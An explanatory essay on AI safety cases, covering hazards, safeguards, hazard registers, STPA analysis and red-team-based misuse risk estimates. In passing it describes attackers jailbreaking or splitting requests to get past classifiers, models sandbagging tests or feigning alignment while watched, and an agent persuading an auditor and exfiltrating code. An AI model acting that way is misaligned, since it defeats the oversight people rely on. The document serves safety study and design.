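# Linking safeguards to hazards in AI safety cases: how safeguards are assigned, ranked, downgraded and removed

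## What are hazards, safeguards and safety cases?

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular system, used for a stated purpose in a stated setting, is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and companies that run railways, oil rigs and chemical plants now write safety cases too. Since 2024, researchers have proposed them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all included them in their safety plans in some form. A safety case links the ways a system could hurt people to the measures meant to prevent that harm. This link is tested most when somebody wants to weaken or switch off one of the measures.

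### Harm, hazard and risk

Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. If a pan of very hot oil is on a kitchen stove within reach of someone's elbow, that state is the hazard, the pan tipping over is the hazardous event, and a burn or house fire is the harm. The hazard exists even if nobody is ever burned. It helps to narrow the definition of a hazard slightly, to a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable conditions, because an engineer can check whether a system is in a given state.

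The cook could remove the hazard altogether by baking the potatoes instead of frying them. If the cook still fries them, a rail around the hob makes the pan less likely to tip, and a lid within reach helps keep any fire small. The rail and the lid are safeguards, which are measures that make a hazard less likely or reduce its harm. The risk that remains with both in place is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

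Suppose a chatbot can coach a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and anyone with a free account can use it. The hazard is that combination of ability and access. The hazardous event is a user getting working instructions (AI researchers more often use the term "threat model" here), and the harm is the illness and death that follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists safeguards that a developer might put around such a model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, read each request and reply and block the bad ones. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to come back. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past these safeguards, and retrains the models on them every 24 hours.

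Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data comes closest to eliminating the hazard, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone can filter so much text completely. In their worked example, the developer therefore combines partial measures, first training on human feedback and then using deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk that remains after both is residual risk, which a named "risk owner" must accept or spend more money to reduce. Training on human feedback can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so a safeguard against one hazard can worsen another, and the risk owner has to accept that as well.

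People writing about AI often define hazards by the size of the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, consider only catastrophes, for instance billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal would then be a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. By the definitions above, it is a hazard from the start, and the amount of damage is part of the estimate of severity. A developer may still limit a safety case to catastrophes, but then needs to cover the safeguards against smaller harms elsewhere.

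### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They built on the proposal Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues made seven months earlier, and worked out what a safety case for a current model would contain.

The objectives define "safe enough." In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, show it has been met. The evidence is the observable material that supports those claims, such as test results, expert surveys and reports from red teams (people whom the developer pays to attack the system). The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Their hypothetical model has a trillion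 parameters, anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, after which the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers presume throughout that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

A cut-down version of the misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues shows how the parts hang together:

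- Top claim: with its safeguards on, the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a threshold T.
  - Claim 1: the assistant can raise that risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
  - Claim 2: while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk along that pathway stays below T.
    - Evidence: the hours that a red team needed to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and a model that turns those hours into an estimate of how many novices would give up.
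  - Claim 3: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use.

The argument is the step from the three lower claims to the top one. Claim 1 is that there is only one path to the harm, claim 2 is that the safeguards on that path are sufficient, and claim 3 is that they will stay in place. If someone switches off a classifier six months later, claim 3 becomes false, whatever the red team found. Claim 2 also depends on the tested safeguards being no stronger than the ones in real use, so a developer who only loosens the classifier after the test can no longer use the test as evidence for that claim.

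A safety case needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found that one published AI template leaves this argument out, placing test results directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. If a model fails a set of hacking exercises, the safety case still needs a reason to believe it would also fail against a real target, such as a bank.

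It is still unclear how useful safety cases are. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do, and that critics say they create false confidence. Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but are more critical of those written for AI, because these tend to be started after the model is finished. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is one piece of evidence among many. The developers' own claims are modest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, say that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for a frontier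 system. This seems right for a complete safety case, but it is a weaker objection to recording which claim each safeguard supports, which a developer can do even if the argument still has gaps.

### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what keeps the harm from happening.

The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which is called an inability argument. A red team works out how someone might use the model to cause the harm, then designs "proxy tasks" that are easier than causing it, so that a model that cannot do the tasks could not cause the harm either. The developer trains the model on these tasks, to make sure it is not hiding a skill or failing to use it, and shows that it still fails. The argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing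 power.

The developer can instead make a control argument, conceding that the model has the ability but arguing that the safeguards contain it. This argument assumes that some users, and perhaps some copies of the model, will pursue the most damaging strategy open to them. The red team plays the part of these users and copies, and tries to get past the monitors, filters and isolation.

The remaining possibility is to grant that the model could do the harm and argue that it won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The evidence for such a trustworthiness argument is good behaviour across many tests. It has well-known soft spots. Users collectively try far more things than testers do, some inputs that set off terrible behaviour are too rare to turn up in a test, and a model that is biding its time would pass the tests as well. (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues add a fourth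 line, deference, for a future in which humans rely on trusted AI advisers to judge other AI systems. It rests on a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.)

Safeguards play a different role in each of these arguments. If a sound inability argument shows that a model can't help someone build biological weapons, the case for that hazard doesn't depend on an output classifier that blocks detailed virology. The developer could switch the classifier off and the conclusion would still hold. The exception is any measure that produced the inability in the first place, such as filtering the training data. A trustworthiness argument relies almost entirely on the training that shaped the model's behaviour, and the monitors and barriers outside the model are a backup in case the argument is wrong. Every safeguard supports the conclusion only in a control argument, which claims that these specific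 measures stop the harm. Some measures may contribute little or overlap with others, but each is part of what the red team attacked.

Now the developer trains a successor that passes the proxy tasks. The classifier hasn't changed, but the inability argument no longer holds, so preventing the harm now depends partly on the classifier. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues start their misuse case with a model whose tests have ruled out the inability argument. Conversely, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind treats a missing capability as a core argument against needing heightened protections.

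In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that existing models lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, including irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were enough to make the safety argument for those risks. By spring 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues note, Anthropic had applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a new model. For some hazards, then, the leading developers have already moved from arguing that models lack dangerous abilities to relying on control.

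They also combine the arguments, and the mix changes over a single model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when the company is least sure how the model will behave, and giving more weight to the model's own good behaviour and to system-level controls as the model gains wider access. OpenAI thus begins with control and adds trustworthiness later. A safety case that relies heavily on a sandbox early on may rely on it much less later, even if the sandbox itself hasn't changed.

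Developers usually mark the point where the inability argument no longer holds with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company-wide policies for severe AI risks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve of them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities,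 and within days extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company proposed thresholds for the whole industry, the first of which concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. These policies cover all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues insist that a safety case must explain why a model below the threshold is safe, as well as confirm that the developer followed its policy.

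### When nobody recorded the hazard

Suppose an engineer takes over a model already in use and finds a filter that blocks any reply containing a long string of encoded text. The filter slows the service and irritates paying customers. The colleague who added it has left, and there is no note explaining why it was added.

She could attack the filter and count how often it fails, but she doesn't know which events it is meant to stop, so she can't measure its miss rate, the probability that it fails to stop them. The filter may be there to catch users who write harmful requests in code to get them past the classifiers, to keep AI agents from passing each other hidden messages, or to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each purpose calls for a different test and a different pass mark. Missing one coded request in fifty might be tolerable if the developer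 bans users who keep trying, but the same miss rate would be poor against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Whether the engineer can remove the filter depends on the residual risk, meaning how much likelier or worse some harm becomes without it. To assess that, she still needs to know which harm the filter is meant to reduce. Switching it off to see what happens doesn't help with rare disasters. Suppose removing the filter pushed the risk to a thousand times the illustrative limit from Buhl, Sett and colleagues, which is one in ten million per year. The chance of a disaster would then be one in ten thousand per year, and the engineer would still have about a 99.999% chance of seeing no disaster in the first month.

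So she either keeps the filter forever or removes it on a guess. Keeping every safeguard is expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. At that expense, someone will eventually ask what a safeguard is for. Safety engineers prepare for this question by recording the hazard when they add the safeguard, in a maintained list called a hazard register.

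## How do developers find the hazards?

Frontier AI companies seem to find hazards mostly through conversation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method. Past accidents are a limited source of ideas. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized incidents rather than the most likely or most severe.

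Older industries have written procedures for finding hazards. Each procedure sets a starting point and a routine for analysts to follow, and the starting point affects which hazards they find.

### Four older methods

Suppose a chatbot can coach a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company guards against this with refusal training, a classifier that checks replies, and human reviewers who read flagged chats and ban accounts.

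Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from component failures. Analysts list the parts of the system and write down how each part could fail, why, what would follow, and which controls already exist. In one row for the chatbot, they might write that the classifier times out in heavy traffic and the service sends unchecked replies to users.

A fault tree works backwards from a harm. Analysts put the harm at the top of a page, work out what would have to happen just before it, and join the causes with "and" or "or". For example, a beginner gets working instructions only if the model complies and the classifier misses the reply. The model might comply because of a jailbreak or because it didn't recognise the request as dangerous.

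A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how the designers intended a process to work. The team applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "none" to each step, looking for departures from that intention that have believable causes and bad consequences. For example, applying "late" to the human review of flagged chats could lead the team to consider a reviewer opening a chat two days after the user got what he wanted.

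A bow-tie diagram has a single event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards go on the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the event. If the event is "a user gets working instructions", jailbreaks and stolen accounts are causes on the left, an outbreak is a consequence on the right, and a warning to the health authorities is a safeguard between the event and the outbreak.

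In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered all four methods but used none. They were studying how an AI company could lose control of the AI agents that write its own code, meaning that staff could no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They object that fault trees and bow-ties trace accidents to broken parts and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and no adversary. FMEA examines one part at a time, so it is less suited to dangers that come from how parts interact. The researchers also decided against multiplying the probabilities of each step towards disaster, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to estimate them from.

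For example, suppose the company replaces the chatbot with a new version that is much better at biology. The classifier blocks everything that its developers trained it to block, the reviewers meet their deadlines and the servers stay up. But the developers trained the classifier on the old model's replies, and the new model can help in ways that those replies never did. No component has failed, so analysts who work through failures one by one could miss the problem.

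A good HAZOP team might still catch it, for instance by applying the guide word "more" to the model's abilities. Carlucci and colleagues rejected the older methods on methodological grounds without trying them on the same scenario, so they gave reasons to expect gaps but didn't measure any.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Developers have used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), among other methods. Nancy Leveson developed it and later refined it with John Thomas, and engineers use it in aviation, rail and car-making. Its premise is that accidents happen when control over a system is inadequate, whether or not any part has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI trained by trial and error, divides it into five steps. Other accounts list four because they don't treat writing safety constraints as a separate step.

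Suppose a company committee has to decide whether to release the new chatbot to the public. The analysts begin with the losses, which are the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. Here the loss is deaths in an outbreak that somebody started with the chatbot's help.

Next the analysts name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system, such as a pan of hot oil being within reach of an elbow. In this example, the hazard is that the chatbot is in public use with safeguards too weak for what it can do. The presence of a malicious user is a condition outside the system, and the analysts assume that one will turn up.

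Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The committee is a controller, the public chatbot service is the process it controls, and "approve release" is a control action. The feedback is test results and red-team reports. The committee also has a "process model", the STPA term for a controller's beliefs about the process it controls. Here those are mostly beliefs about how capable the chatbot is. If they are wrong, the committee can follow its own rules perfectly and still make a dangerous decision.

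Drawing the diagram can expose gaps before the analysis proper begins. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the controls at a generic AI company from developers' public documents and from legislation. They found an executive who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but no stated feedback channel for that decision. For pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops, they found no named controller at all. (Somebody inside the companies may well have the job, as they acknowledge, but an outsider can't tell.)

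With the diagram finished, the analysts take each control action and look for ways it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action, and the release decision can go wrong in all of them:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "approve release" |
|---|---|
| Not providing it | The committee holds back an update that repairs a safeguard, and the weaker version stays in public use. |
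| Providing it | The committee approves a chatbot whose skill in biology exceeds anything the classifier faced in testing. |
| Providing it too early, too late or out of order | The committee approves the release before the red team has reported. |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The approval stands for another year while outsiders build tools that make the chatbot more capable. |

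People in a meeting could easily overlook the example in the top row, because withholding a release feels like the safe choice.

The analysts then work out why each unsafe action might happen. They call these explanations loss scenarios, and Carlucci and colleagues sort them by where the control loop fails, using a scheme by Thomas. The committee may have accurate feedback and still decide badly, for example by approving the release after the red team reported the new skill because a competitor was about to launch. The feedback may also be wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller who underestimates an AI system, either because new abilities emerged or because the system deliberately underperformed in its tests. The company then uses safeguards designed for a weaker system.

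A sound decision can also fail when it is carried out. The committee may limit access to vetted users, but other users can still get in because their old login credentials keep working. The decision may also have less effect than the committee expected, for instance if it withdraws the chatbot after other automated services have already copied and passed on the harmful output.

Finally, the analysts write the constraints, which are the conditions that must hold to prevent the hazard. They can get the main one by negating the hazard: the chatbot must not be in public use unless its safeguards are strong enough for its abilities. A second constraint covers what to do if the first is violated (detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the chatbot), and a third covers recovery after a loss. The loss scenarios add more specific requirements. Somebody with no stake in the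 launch date needs the power to block the launch, testers need to check whether the chatbot is deliberately underperforming, and an engineer needs to confirm that each restriction took effect. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the forms that such requirements can take, including timing limits, confirmation steps and interface changes, and recommends wording them so that engineers can test them.

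A safeguard added this way already has a written record of its purpose. With such a record, the engineer in the earlier example, who inherited a filter without knowing what it was for, could have traced it back to a constraint, a loss scenario and a hazard.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius analysed an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent has access to valuable code, may not be trustworthy, and could pass the code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, based on a control argument, which Mylius could check. Mylius started from 18 hazards, concentrated on one of them (the agent sending sensitive data outside the company), and traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes.

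The causes are both technical and human. In one scenario, the staff in charge detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because research managers want the job finished and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and the failure goes unnoticed because the system doesn't check that the wipe worked. In a third, the agent talks a human auditor into approving work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious. This requires both an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can persuade them, so an analyst who looked only at the software or only at the staff would miss one of the causes.

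Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured search may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. The comparison with the sketch is weak, since the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have produced similar results.

Barrett and colleagues worked at a more general level. They took a simple control loop, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI, and asked how the AI's characteristics could cause each part of the loop to fail. They turned the answers into a table of prompts for people analysing real systems. Some entries concern the AI, such as goals that differ from the intended ones in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Others concern the people in charge, who may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or may relax a safety rule after a quiet period that was mostly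 due to luck. The team tried the table on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to scan chats for bomb threats, and reported that it was straightforward to apply and that many of its rows were relevant. Because the team tested its own table, the trial provides little evidence about how well other people could use it. The study doesn't cover systems with several interacting AI agents or systems that modify their own training.

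Carlucci and colleagues took hazard analysis furthest, studying a coding agent at a generic AI company that already has monitoring, code review and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach). The STPA part of their study has six losses, eight hazards, three controllers and seven control actions, which yielded 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate copy of it condensed them into about 30 general types. They single out one unsafe action, a kill command sent after the agent has already produced something harmful. The command may be late because the safety team saw the problem at once but waited for approval, or because the alert sat in a queue. Developers that have published a figure report that a human looks at a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends.

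One of the eight hazards is that safeguards "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". Constraint SC-4a restates this as a rule that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The restatement adds little analysis, but the words "actual" and "at all times" make it useful. They mean that a company can break the rule by upgrading the model, letting a safeguard decay, or having been wrong about the model from the start.

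The team found the decay by applying another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause problems. In the pattern they identified, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and all weaken control. The researchers derived this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs in any company.

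STPA is systematic only after someone has chosen the losses, and all six that Carlucci and colleagues chose are losses to the developer, such as stolen intellectual property, lost revenue or lost control of its own infrastructure. They deliberately left out deaths among the public because they considered these losses to society, and thought mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That is defensible for a study of internal coding agents. But if a company reused the list for the public chatbot, an outbreak would appear only as damage to the company's reputation, revenue and legal standing.

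### Does the method find more?

None of the three studies tested this. Barrett and colleagues say that they did not compare their framework with others, and that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with those from the company's current techniques, and track the cost.

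Carlucci and colleagues make the boldest claim, that their findings would not have emerged from analysing the model alone. This is convincing, because a test of what a model can do will not reveal that nobody is responsible for restricting it. But it shows only that STPA can find problems that model tests miss. A dozen experienced staff might also have identified the slow kill command if asked in a workshop what could go wrong with the company's procedures.

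Some evidence for STPA comes from outside AI. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's report that it found hazards which common, less structured methods had missed, though Leveson invented the method. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months on the reliability of a service, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight and concerned outages, and no second team used another method for comparison.

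A fair test of STPA would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, have only one team use STPA, and ask outsiders to judge the hazards each team found. The results would probably vary from team to team. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and value STPA because it makes those judgements visible enough to audit.

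Software can make part of the work exhaustive. In the tool that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents, a conventional program creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action, and a language model fills the slots in. This prevents the model from skipping a combination. The list of control actions, however, comes from the person who describes the system. If that person forgets that the sales team can grant a customer an exemption from the classifier, the program creates no slots for it, and the finished table looks complete. (Engineers have ways of estimating how many hazards a search has missed, which matter for exactly this reason.)

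### Starting from what the model can do

Developers' own safety policies mostly start from capability thresholds rather than from losses or control actions. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as using capability as a proxy for risk. Regulators in older industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable.

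The proxy leaves out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. A model is more dangerous if it has internet access or if capable people want to misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on tendencies such as undermining safeguards, and pay less systematic attention to the access a model has and the setting it works in. They add that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate when they are no longer tied to a concrete accident. If a developer added a classifier because a model reached a certain level, and the model is still at that level, the threshold doesn't help the developer decide whether to keep or remove the classifier.

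The drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe shows the difference between the two approaches. Suppose a model's abilities stay the same for a year while staff trim the monitoring rules and grant exceptions. By the end of the year, SC-4a may have been false for months. But the model has crossed no threshold, so nothing prompts a review unless the policy separately requires someone to recheck the safeguards.

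Thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can publish one in advance, and testers can check a model against it before release. SC-4a is harder to check, because abilities and safeguards have no common scale on which to "match", and somebody has to devise a test for each pairing. STPA also needs the information that threshold testing produces. Mylius points out that evaluation results inform the controllers' process models. For example, the release committee knows how capable the chatbot is only because somebody measured it. Mylius adds that STPA can also show where a threshold is needed because an action becomes unsafe only above a certain level of ability.

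### What counts as a hazard

All of these methods assume that analysts agree on what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues argue that people who write AI safety cases disagree about this. Some authors count any route to a catastrophe. Others focus on models that scheme against their developers, or on superintelligent ones. Buhl, Sett and colleagues include a wider range, such as help with making weapons. Feakins and colleagues also ask who gets to decide when something like a badly specified goal counts as a hazard. That question would become urgent if a regulator had to judge the cases, because two developers with similar models could report very different numbers of hazards by using different definitions.

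Inconsistent definitions of "hazard" also affect which safeguards are recorded. A register that lists only catastrophes would leave out training that stops a chatbot from flattering vulnerable users. Someone reading the register later could reasonably conclude that the training serves no safety purpose.

Feakins and colleagues sketch the kind of safety case they would prefer in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing arguments as diagrams. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used this notation. The top claim in the sketch is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two "hazardous events": the model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while it waits for a chance to pursue other goals. For each event,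 the argument divides into what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, and every branch ends in evidence from published research. The division into stages reflects their complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

The case study is less successful as an example of consistent definitions. Neither knowing how to build a weapon nor being deceptively aligned is an event, so under the definitions Feakins and colleagues use, both look more like hazards than hazardous events. The top claim is also limited to catastrophes, a restriction they question in other people's work. Because they took both examples from existing safety-case sketches, the study shows how to argue about a known hazard but not how to find one.

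Feakins and colleagues see no reason why frontier AI developers shouldn't list hazards and reduce their risks, as older industries do, even though the technology is new. They accept that many of those industries' quantitative methods may not work well for systems this unpredictable.

A better reply, drawn from Mylius, is about priorities. Developers' policies concentrate on a few "tripwires", abilities that could plausibly lead to enormous damage. Mylius agrees that a company that already knows which hazards worry it most should work on preventing those before attempting full coverage. Staff time is limited, few people at AI companies have training in hazard analysis, and a thorough process can turn into paperwork. Mylius draws on the Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, in advising that such analysis stay focused on action.

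This is a good argument about the order of work, and STPA allows for it, because analysts can pick one loss and pursue only the unsafe actions that lead to it. It is a weaker justification for an inconsistent definition. Writing down a hazard takes a few minutes even if analysing it properly may take weeks, so a developer can define hazards broadly, list the ones it knows about, and mark most of them "not yet analysed".

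## How is each safeguard tied to the hazards it is meant to control?

A hazard register, also called a hazard log, can be an ordinary spreadsheet. Each row lists one hazard and its safeguards, so anyone who wants to change a safeguard can look up which hazards it is meant to control.

For the company whose public chatbot could help a beginner make a pathogen, one row might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
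|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot can give serious help with a weapon, and members of the public can open accounts. |
| Cause | A user disguises a request with a jailbreak, or the model doesn't recognise a request as dangerous. |
| Safeguards | Account vetting, refusal training, output classifier, activity monitoring |
| Evidence of effect | Red-team results for each safeguard, with the date and the model version |
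| Assumptions | Attackers are no more skilled than the red team. The model in use is no more capable than the one tested. |
| Owner | Head of the misuse team |
| Status | Controlled; review due before the next model release |

The cause field is included because a safeguard often works against only some of a hazard's causes. Account vetting, for example, doesn't stop someone who uses a stolen account, because the account's owner has already passed. The evidence has to concern the hazard in the same row. A classifier's score on detecting insults is little evidence of how well it catches instructions for growing a virus.

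The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to be valid. The owner, a named person or post with the authority to act, should reopen the row when an assumption stops being true, even if the safeguards have not changed.

Companies use different words for status, but a hazard is typically "open" until somebody has shown that the safeguards control it well enough. It is "closed" when it needs no more work, either because the safeguards are good enough or because the hazard no longer exists, for instance after the company has withdrawn the model.

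### Blank rows and blank columns

The company can redraw the register as a grid, with hazards down the side, safeguards across the top, and a mark wherever a safeguard acts on a hazard.

A row without marks means a hazard has no safeguard, so the company has to add one, restrict the system, or get the risk owner to accept the risk in writing. A row full of marks can be nearly as bad if no evidence supports any of them.

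A column without marks represents a safeguard with no recorded hazard, such as the filter for encoded text, whose purpose nobody had written down. Somebody may have forgotten to record the hazard, or it may have disappeared when the company retired an older product. The filter may also have nothing to do with safety and exist to protect copyright. The grid doesn't show which explanation is right, so a blank column is a reason to search old incident reports and ask the security team before deciding whether to switch the filter off.

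Analysts can find hazards that have no safeguard by going through the list of hazards and asking what controls each one. This check will not find safeguards that nobody linked to a hazard. To find those, analysts need to list every safeguard in use and ask which hazard each one is meant to control.

### A worked example with two hazards

The company also runs AI agents that write code, which creates a second hazard. The figures in the table below are invented. The table's headings name the events being counted, because a state such as "the chatbot can help and the public can use it" has no yearly rate.

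| | H1: a user gets serious help with a weapon | H2: an agent acts outside its authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 20 |
| Miss rate of account vetting | 0.5 | – |
| Miss rate of refusal training | 0.2 | – |
| Miss rate of output classifier | 0.05 | – |
| Miss rate of network isolation | – | 0.02 |
| Miss rate of activity monitoring | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Expected events per year** | **0.15** | **0.12** |

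For H1, 100 people a year try to get help with a weapon. Account vetting misses 50% of them, leaving 50 attempts. Refusal training misses 20% of those, leaving 10, and the classifier misses 5% of those 10, leaving 0.5. Monitoring fails to stop 30% of what remains, so the company should expect 0.15 events a year, or roughly one every seven years. For H2, network isolation cuts 20 attempts to 0.4, and monitoring cuts that to 0.12.

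The total is 0.27 events a year. If events happen independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 24%.

Multiplying the miss rates in this way assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a jailbreak that works on the model may well work on the classifier too. The total also counts all events equally. Serious help with a weapon could be far worse than an agent editing a file without permission, so a company that wants one figure for harm has to weight events by severity.

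Monitoring appears in both columns of the grid, so it is easy to see that cutting it back to save money on the chatbot could also weaken control of the agents. Its miss rate happens to be 0.3 in both columns, but recognising a user who spreads a weapons project over dozens of innocent-looking chats is a different task from noticing an agent that copies files to an outside server. Each pair of safeguard and hazard therefore needs its own miss rate, supported by its own evidence.

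### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In a real register, someone has to find these numbers. The 2025 misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, is a detailed attempt to find them for a hazard like H1. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents that safety case as one of several ways to use test results to decide whether to release a model.

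The case measures safeguards by how much extra time they make an attacker spend. It covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers out of the guarded assistant. They can reword a request, break it into pieces or buy a jailbreak on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered for the time they spent.

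The curves are useful only if the red-teamers are at least as good at breaking the safeguards as the novices, and try as hard. The developer in the example hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who fall far behind. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder could profit from a launch. They can also start with the easiest requests, which a novice with a project to finish couldn't do.

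Bans and identity checks need special handling during red-teaming. Repeatedly banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to determine how large that penalty should be.

The daily retraining on newly found jailbreaks is the other safeguard that is awkward to test. A red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next retraining, but the experts judge that a novice could use only about three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

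The time then goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. The expected damage per year is

$$R = a \, D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long novices keep going before they stop, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. Only *p(t)* changes between the two calculations.

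Safeguards enter the model by delaying success. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant needs *r/Q* days for *r* requests. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra *E(r)* days, which comes from the red team. The novice therefore reaches the same chance of success later:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

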